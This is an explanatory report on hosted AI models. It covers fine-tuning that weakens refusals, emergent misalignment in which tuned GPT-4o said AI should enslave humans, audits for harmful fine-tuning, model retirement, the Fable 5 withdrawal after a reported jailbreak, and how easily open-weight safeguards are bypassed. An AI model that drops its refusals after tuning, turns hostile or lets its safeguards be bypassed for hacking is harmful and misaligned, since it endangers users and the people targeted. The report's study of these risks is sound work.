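Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo part of this training even when the customer's data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The researchers gave the model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies given the most harmful grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 33.8% after training on Dolly. For Meta's open-weight Llama 2, the share rose from near zero to 16% to 19%.

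Recipes and homework answers may have this effect because the examples reward the model for answering and hardly ever for refusing, so it becomes less likely to refuse. The researchers also ran a test with a small number of openly harmful examples. It cost only $0.20 on OpenAI's API, and the model then complied with many kinds of harmful request that the examples hadn't covered. In a policy brief on this work, Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute at Stanford University, concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the model's guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the percentages won't carry over to newer ones. But an honest shop could still weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the shop's own emails, and never think to check.

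In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used 6,000 programming examples in which the reply contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On eight questions chosen for the purpose, about 20% of the tuned model's answers were plainly hostile or harmful, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never answered this way. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the tuned model's rate was about 6%.

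The study's comparisons make it convincing. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it to teach a security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change, and the deception seems to have mattered. The model may have learned to act like the sort of character who would slip a flaw into someone's program. This failure differs from the one Qi and colleagues found because Betley and colleagues' model still usually refused directly harmful requests, so a provider that checks only whether a tuned model refuses could miss it.

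Customers have reason to check what their training examples have in common. A company that trained a sales assistant on thousands of slightly misleading replies might end up with a model that also behaves badly outside sales. Nobody has shown that this happens with ordinary sales data, but testing the tuned model on a few unrelated questions costs almost nothing.

### Can providers catch a bad training job?

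Researchers have shown that people can evade the screening of training data, so a provider also has to examine the fine-tuned model.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an automated way to detect harmful fine-tuning. They gave an AI agent the training file and the model from before and after fine-tuning, and had it investigate and assign a risk score. They ran over 1,400 of these audits on eight known kinds of attack and five harmless models. At a threshold where 1% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks, while basic content checks on the data couldn't detect any of them.

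A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for checking individual prompts, but it is more manageable for training jobs because there are far fewer of them. OpenAI's customers trained hundreds of thousands of models in roughly the first seven months of GPT-3.5 fine-tuning. At 300,000 models, the agent would have raised about 13 false alarms a day, which a small team could review by hand. The audits would also cost OpenAI money, and a $4.50 training job leaves little to pay for them.

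Providers can also try to prevent or repair the damage. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside GPT-4o that became more active in models with the problem Betley and colleagues had described. Fine-tuning those models on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to fix them. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) compared several methods that a provider could apply during a customer's fine-tuning job. Mixing carefully selected ordinary instructions and answers into the training data worked best overall. These methods work when a customer causes the problem by accident. Someone who wants a harmful model will keep trying until one gets through, so the provider also needs to detect the attempt and act against the account.

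All of these defences depend on the provider running the training. When someone fine-tunes an open-weight model themselves, nobody else sees the data or tests the result. Hosted fine-tuning is easier to police in that respect. OpenAI said in 2024 that it kept running automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them.

Strict checks can also cause problems for customers. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose training file OpenAI had rejected as unsafe insists that it was clean and asks for an explanation. Another complains that a dataset was blocked a month after they had put time and money into it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis says that a dataset that had earlier produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI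 had released a fix and suggested waiting a day or two. Outsiders can't check these complaints without seeing the data, but the GPT-4.1 mini case looks like an error in OpenAI's test. OpenAI names the categories a model failed, which helps a bit, but it doesn't publish the pass marks or how often it blocks models by mistake.

### When does a customer become a provider under EU law?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, among other duties. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model has in a sense made a new one, so these duties can fall on it too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a customer becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of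 the computing that went into training the original.

Hosted customers usually can't know that figure because providers keep it secret, so the Commission set fixed limits to use instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both limits. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running the model. If GPT-4.1 were a dense model the size of GPT-3, the $75 job above would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is a ten-thousandth of the lower limit and a millionth of the higher one. To reach the higher limit, a customer would have to train on about 3 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $80 million at GPT-4.1's rate. GPT-4.1's real size is unknown, but the model would have to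 be enormous to change this conclusion.

A company that did exceed the threshold with a model outside the systemic-risk class would only have to meet the duties for its own modification, such as documenting the data it added. If the model were in that class, the company would take on the full set of duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission.

These limits sensibly spare small businesses from paperwork meant for companies like OpenAI, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how a modification changes a model. Betley and colleagues drastically changed GPT-4o's behaviour with 6,000 examples, using far less computing than any of these limits. A customer who did the same by accident wouldn't legally be the provider of the resulting model. The customer could still have duties under other parts of the Act that depend on what a product is for, such as the rules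 for software that screens job applicants.

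## What happens to customers when a model is changed, retired or withdrawn?

Even customers who never fine-tune a model build their prompts, tests and sometimes whole businesses around one that a provider runs. The provider can retire that model on a schedule, or change the model served under the same name without the customer noticing. It can also withdraw a model overnight, as Anthropic did in June 2026 on the US government's orders.

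### Planned retirement

Providers retire old models mainly to free up chips for new ones, the reason given in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Some providers give customers more time to prepare than others.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, such as those for coding or deep research. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it.

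Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. An earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* page set the minimum at six months, which is how much notice Claude 2 customers got in 2025. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each new model, usually a year after launch. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and stops accepting new users for the old model a month before retiring it. Google has recently given much shorter notice on the Gemini API. The table combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's schedules with Google's announcements and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's release notes.

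| Model | Notice promised | Notice given | Requests after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 months | 6 months | Fail |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 months | 3 months | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 60 days | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No fixed period | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No fixed period | 14 days | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No fixed period | None in the release notes | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

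Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later, although its introductory price was supposed to last until the end of the year. Gemini 4 Argon will have lasted nine weeks.

Sending requests for an old model to a new one can keep a customer's product running, which is probably what a shop with a chatbot wants. But the software may still break. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash changed how the model calls tools, replaced the setting that controls reasoning and removed the sampling settings. A company that has to validate its software before using it might prefer an error message to an answer from a model it has never tested.

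### What migration involves

The customer first has to find every place where its software names the old model. Anthropic helps with this by letting customers export their usage by API key and model. OpenAI advises running representative requests through both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. The customer then fixes whatever got worse, and may have to rewrite prompts, remove settings that the new model rejects and raise its limits on reply length, since newer Claude models split the same text into more tokens.

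This work isn't difficult, but it can take weeks. If a company has 40 prompts and each takes half a day to test and repair, one person needs 20 working days, about half of Anthropic's notice period.

Sometimes customers can't find a suitable replacement. In a Google forum thread, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer writes that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model that could reliably do one simple task in their app. They say Gemini 3 Flash got the task wrong 90% of the time and Gemini 3.1 would cost too much. Google gave three weeks' notice before shutting the preview down.

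Planning ahead doesn't always help either. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a customer preparing for a June 2026 retirement asks which model to move to, because the newer ones were still previews. Google then kept both 2.5 models running until December. In September it said that they were not deprecated and that it would serve existing users until further notice, which it gave six weeks later.

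To check a published result, researchers have to run the same test on the same model, which they can't do once the provider retires it. If they use a newer model and get a different answer, they can't tell whether the first study was wrong or the model was different. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January, for example, other teams won't be able to repeat Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment on it, though they can run a different experiment that looks for the same effect in open-weight models.

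Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model cuts off researchers who need it for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again. That would solve the problem, but Anthropic hasn't given a date.

### Same name, different model

A dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is meant to refer to one fixed version of a model. An alias such as "gemini-flash-latest" refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. Google moved that alias to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a customer using it could have changed models without editing any code. An alias saves migration work, but a new model may reach the customer's end users before the customer has tested it.

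Requesting a model by a specific name doesn't always guarantee that a customer gets that model. After Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A researcher who reran an old script could get results from the newer model and report them under the older model's name.

Drift became a public argument in 2023, when many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse and a study seemed to prove them right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's score on judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

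Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have got a perfect score. The June version had mostly switched to saying "no". When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, the drop in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would give. The code result had a similar problem, because the test counted the formatting marks that the June version put around its code as a failure. With the marks removed, its code did better than the March version's.

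Critics are right that the study provided little evidence about whether GPT-4 had become less able. But a change in a model's behavior can cost customers as much as a loss of ability. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, however good the code was.

More recent work tests whether an API serves the model it names. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to commercial hosts of Meta's open-weight Llama models and to a copy running on the original weights. They then used a statistical test to check whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model, and 11 of the 31 services failed. A host may have compressed the weights to save memory, for example, and considered the result close enough, so a failure is not necessarily fraud.

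The method needs a trusted copy to compare against, and outsiders don't have one for GPT or Claude. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on a model's text do not reliably detect subtle swaps, such as a compressed version or a substitute that answers only some of the requests. They suggest running models on secure hardware that can prove which weights it has loaded. Until providers offer that, customers of a closed model have to trust that they are getting the model named.

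The software around a model can also change while the weights stay the same. Fortune reports that developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its Claude Code tool and made it worse. Pinning a dated model doesn't protect customers from changes like this or from a new safety classifier.

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and withdrew it that Friday. It had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

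On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models. At least five other companies called. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it didn't explain.

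A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would comply by disabling both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

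Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This is especially hard with an API, because even if Anthropic had checked every account holder's passport, it wouldn't have known who was typing into a customer's chatbot.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could produce the exploit, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5.

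The government considered the jailbreak much more serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only when the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

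The government's case is stronger if it rests on the safeguards rather than on this one exploit. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Outside researchers found a gap in them within two days of launch. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

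But nobody had found one in June. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions any defender would ask. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, "not based on a phone call", and that no other department had to sign off on it (S&P Global, 2026). The public technical evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down. Still, Anthropic named other models that could do the same thing, and the government didn't restrict any of them. An official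 told Axios that this was because no other model had reached the level set by Mythos, but the jailbreak hadn't exposed any of Mythos's capabilities.

The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. This history makes the lack of published criteria look worse, though it doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite.

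### Is using a model an export?

The department cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its export regulations let it require a company to get a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The department can do this in a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

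The Commerce Department treated a model as a controlled item and use of it through an API as an export. Both steps in this legal argument were new, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's own bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that House members didn't think the bureau already had that power.

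Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the regulations in more detail. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if it reveals the technology. Fable users see the model's replies but not its weights. The government could answer that users can copy a model by training another on its replies. However, giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the regulations, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

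Rozenshtein finds the authority at least plausible, because some individual replies might count as controlled information if they help someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter named the two models, not a kind of reply. The rule on military intelligence also covers specific countries, including China and Russia, so it is hard to see how it justifies requiring a licence for Canadians.

Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and had developers in Canada, according to The Next Web (2026). The effect on those developers led Legion to sue the government on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

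The department claimed that export law covers models served through an API, but it lifted its order before a court could test the claim. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, therefore goes too far in calling the episode formal confirmation that the law covers them.

Four members of Congress from both parties had also asked the department what evidence it had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The last question mattered most to customers deciding whether to wait or rebuild their products.

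### What came back on 1 July

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers of the big cloud providers had to wait a little longer. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

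Fable kept its name but no longer behaved quite as it had in its first three days, so a customer who had tested it on 10 June had to test it again. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. It admitted that the classifier would also redirect harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users were complaining of worse performance within days.

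Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have prevented the dispute, or at least narrowed it to a specific question.

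Most customers seem to have coped by going back to an older model. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 and the rest of its range available, and few businesses can have come to depend on Fable in three days. Customers whose software switched automatically to the newest model were the most exposed, a risk that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. A similar order against a model that had been on sale for a year would do far more damage.

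The order made customers and governments outside the United States more interested in models that nobody can switch off. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose by over 30% on the following Monday, though the company had also just released a new open-weight model. He also reports that Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter the week before. Most of that week came before the suspension, so low prices explain the ranking better than fear of American export controls does.

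### Windsurf loses Claude

In 2025, Anthropic cut off a customer for commercial reasons. Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on models from several companies, and that spring the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy it for around $3 billion. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for all of it.

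Two days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that the company was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. He also said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Both reasons are plausible, since a shortage would explain why Anthropic cut off a customer and the expected sale to OpenAI would explain why it chose Windsurf. Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other hosts, stopped offering the models to free users and let other users connect with their own Anthropic keys. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July, Cognition bought Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product.

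The models stayed on sale to everyone else throughout. A provider's promise to give notice before retiring a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular customer can use it until then. Companies that compete with their provider, or might be bought by one of its competitors, have the most reason to worry about losing access.

### What customers can do

A large customer can try to negotiate a contract that protects it if a provider cuts off access for commercial reasons. The contract could require notice before the customer loses capacity or a model is retired, and a refund of unused credits. OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running. A small customer on standard terms can't expect any of this. No contract could have kept Fable available on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the order.

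A second supplier can help, but the right choice depends on the risk. Buying Claude from Amazon as well as from Anthropic makes a loss like Windsurf's less disruptive, and Amazon sets its own retirement dates. That arrangement didn't help in June, when Fable became unavailable on every cloud, but an account with OpenAI or Google would have. Those companies are also American, however, and Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models. Forrester's *Total Recall* suggests considering suppliers in other regions and models that run locally.

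A customer can't rely on a backup without testing it. Forrester recommends a software layer that can send requests to different providers, and a list of every process that depends on one named model. Greenberg Traurig adds that switching providers may break the customer's promises to its own clients about where their data goes, so lawyers should review the second provider before an emergency. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* exaggerates the risk for most businesses when it calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability", but testing a backup is a minimum precaution and is cheap. Running 200 requests the size of the handbook example through GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $59, so a weekly test would cost around $3,100 a year.

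The same tests, run on the main model, can reveal an unannounced change if the change is large enough. Suppose a model normally passes 90% of 200 tasks. Its score will often move two or three points by chance, and a drop is unlikely to be chance only if it reaches about six points. Detecting a two-point drop would take about 1,700 tasks. Customers should also check simple things that vary less, such as reply format, reply length and how often the model refuses.

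Open-weight models are the only backup that no provider can withdraw. Customers give up some quality by using them, as DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best closed models. Price is rarely the obstacle, since the larger version of V4 cost $3.48 per million output tokens when Fable 5 cost $50. A hosted copy is enough for customers who worry about retirement or a dispute with one provider. Those who worry about losing every host need to download the weights, obtain the hardware and test the model on their own tasks in advance.

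## Does hosted access still limit misuse when similar models can be downloaded?

Open-weight models protect customers from a sudden withdrawal, but they are just as available to people whom OpenAI or Anthropic would ban. A scammer who loses an account can download an open-weight model or rent one from a host that checks its customers less. Many of AI Dungeon's players similarly left in 2021 for a competitor that used an open-source model.

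A provider's safeguards prevent only the harm that a wrongdoer couldn't do with the best downloadable model, and only until someone publishes weights as good as the hosted model's. Suppose a hosted model with no safeguards could write working exploits for 60 out of 100 software flaws, and the best open-weight model could do it for 50 of those 60. Perfect safeguards would keep attackers from getting exploits for the other ten. If an open-weight model later matched the hosted one, the safeguards would no longer prevent any of these exploits, even though the provider's classifiers might block as many requests as before.

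How much hosted access still limits misuse depends on the harm. Open-weight models can already write convincing fake reviews, so a ban from ChatGPT does very little to stop a spammer. Breaking into well-defended software is a newer ability, and most of the evidence on how far open-weight models lag in dangerous skills is about hacking.

### How large is the gap?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. It measures how many days each open-weight model came after the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score of 337. It was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177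 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, at 368.

Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so it looks smallest right after a release. Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

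Other researchers have found larger gaps, especially in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's estimates since early 2025, including Barry's hacking estimate from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private test data.

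| Source | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, best open-weight model of June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
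| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. It has narrowed on AISI's hacking tests, where it was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's average for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

### Why general scores can mislead

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on similar questions or even the same ones. This may be why the gap between open-weight and closed models is about twice as large on private tests.

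A model can also be strong in general and weak at one dangerous skill. Raschka's general index puts Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, only three months behind. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most capable hacking models ran their own code on the target, the most serious result, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but Kimi K3 never did.

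Those closed models ran with their safeguards off, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the comparison shows what safeguards could keep from an attacker. In July, on the hardest part of this test, safeguards could have withheld everything the closed models could do. But many attacks don't need an exploit this difficult, and TechInformed reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network.

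Other errors make open-weight models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. AISI didn't try to tune the open-weight models for its tests, but an attacker might spend weeks doing so. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could try the DeepSeek model 71 times for the same money. Those attempts would be easy to check, because an exploit either works or doesn't. But repetition doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all, and V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier.

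Safeguards matter more than any of these errors. Benchmarks compare what models can do, but a criminal has to use Fable with its classifiers on and can use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. An open-weight model may therefore already be the best one available to someone who wants an exploit, even though it scores lower on every index.

### What Moonshot could do before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro

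A developer that publishes weights can still limit what the model learns. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

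Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts by having the model try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model is still very capable at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3% on the same test. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, but it had little reason to invent a result that makes its precaution look so weak.

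The cuts probably made even less than a 9.5-point difference to attackers. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%. Someone who could already use that model would have gained less than five points from the uncut version of Kimi.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of hacking ability with an open release, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a weak defence, because those models came with classifiers and monitoring, and K3.1 Pro doesn't. It would be fairer to compare K3.1 Pro with the best model that attackers can use freely, and by that standard DeepSeek's score makes Moonshot's decision look more reasonable. But if every developer compares its model with the last open release, each can say that its model adds only a little hacking ability, while the total available to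 attackers keeps rising.

Moonshot also had to choose one level of hacking ability for everybody, whereas Anthropic can let a vetted testing firm write exploits while blocking other customers. Moonshot's cuts to that ability apply equally to a criminal and to a hospital's security team, until one of them has the money and skill to train it back in. Moonshot can't undo that retraining or find out who has done it.

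### Copying a model through its outputs

Open-weight developers may also narrow the gap through distillation, in which a developer sends a hosted model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar replies. This is the same supervised training as in the email sorter example, except that another company's model writes the right answers. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, the output for a million replies of 1,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, a small fraction of the cost of developing a large model.

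Calling this "copying" is slightly misleading, because the developer never gets the weights and needs a capable model to start with. The method mostly saves the developer the work of producing good answers, which would otherwise take experts or a lot of trial and error.

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Forkast reports that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts were involved. If that is right, well-funded companies got past the account checks that stop a person from collecting extra trial credits.

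Forkast also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Fable. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and the British and American institutes published their test of Kimi K3 on 23 July. In those few weeks, Moonshot could have collected plenty of Fable's replies and used them in the last stage of training, but those replies can't account for most of what a model with 2.8 trillion weights had learned.

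Providers prohibit distillation in their terms and hide the model's reasoning, which would be more useful for training a rival model than the answer alone. Anthropic also limits how new API accounts can reuse this reasoning. These measures slow copying but don't prevent it, since customers will only pay for a model that gives useful answers, and a rival can train on those answers.

Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at exploits than on general tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This is plausibly because a developer can learn only from the replies it gets, and classifiers withhold many replies about hacking. If so, a provider's safeguards also slow the spread of dangerous skills to other companies' models. Any delay was short in this case, since Kimi K3's successor scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's exploit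 test three months later. Moonshot attributed the improvement to its own training.

### What open weights offer

The strongest argument for open weights is that they stay available. This matters to any business or researcher who could lose access to a hosted model if the provider retires it or if it becomes subject to an order like the one against Fable.

Privacy can be equally strong, but only for those who run the model themselves. A hospital that does so doesn't have to send patient records to a provider or rely on its promise to delete them, but it does need the hardware. Forkast puts Kimi K3's weights at 1.4 terabytes, so the hospital would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the weights. It could use a smaller model or pay a company to host K3, but using a host would again mean trusting someone else with its data.

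Researchers benefit from downloadable weights because they can look inside the model and no provider can cut off their access. AISI says that some of its own safety research requires access to weights. But the weights alone don't show how a model came to behave as it does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

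The right to adapt a model depends on its licence. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a custom one. TechInformed reports that some businesses that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that large products built on it must carry branding, but that these conditions don't apply to a company that uses and modifies the model internally. Whatever the licence says, anyone who downloads a model can also remove its refusals.

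Supporters also argue that open weights make AI less dependent on a few companies. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone. No provider could have switched these projects off. But the models they use are small and specialised. Few companies can afford to train a model like Kimi K3, and everyone else depends on those companies to publish future models of that kind.

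### What hosting still offers

The provider of a hosted model can still ban users, watch for misuse and improve safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable's classifier. If Z.ai improved the safeguards on an open-weight model, an attacker could keep using the old copy.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested this difference for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the comparison, but government testers found similarly weak safeguards on other open-weight models. Kimi K3 helped them develop exploits without refusing, and AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

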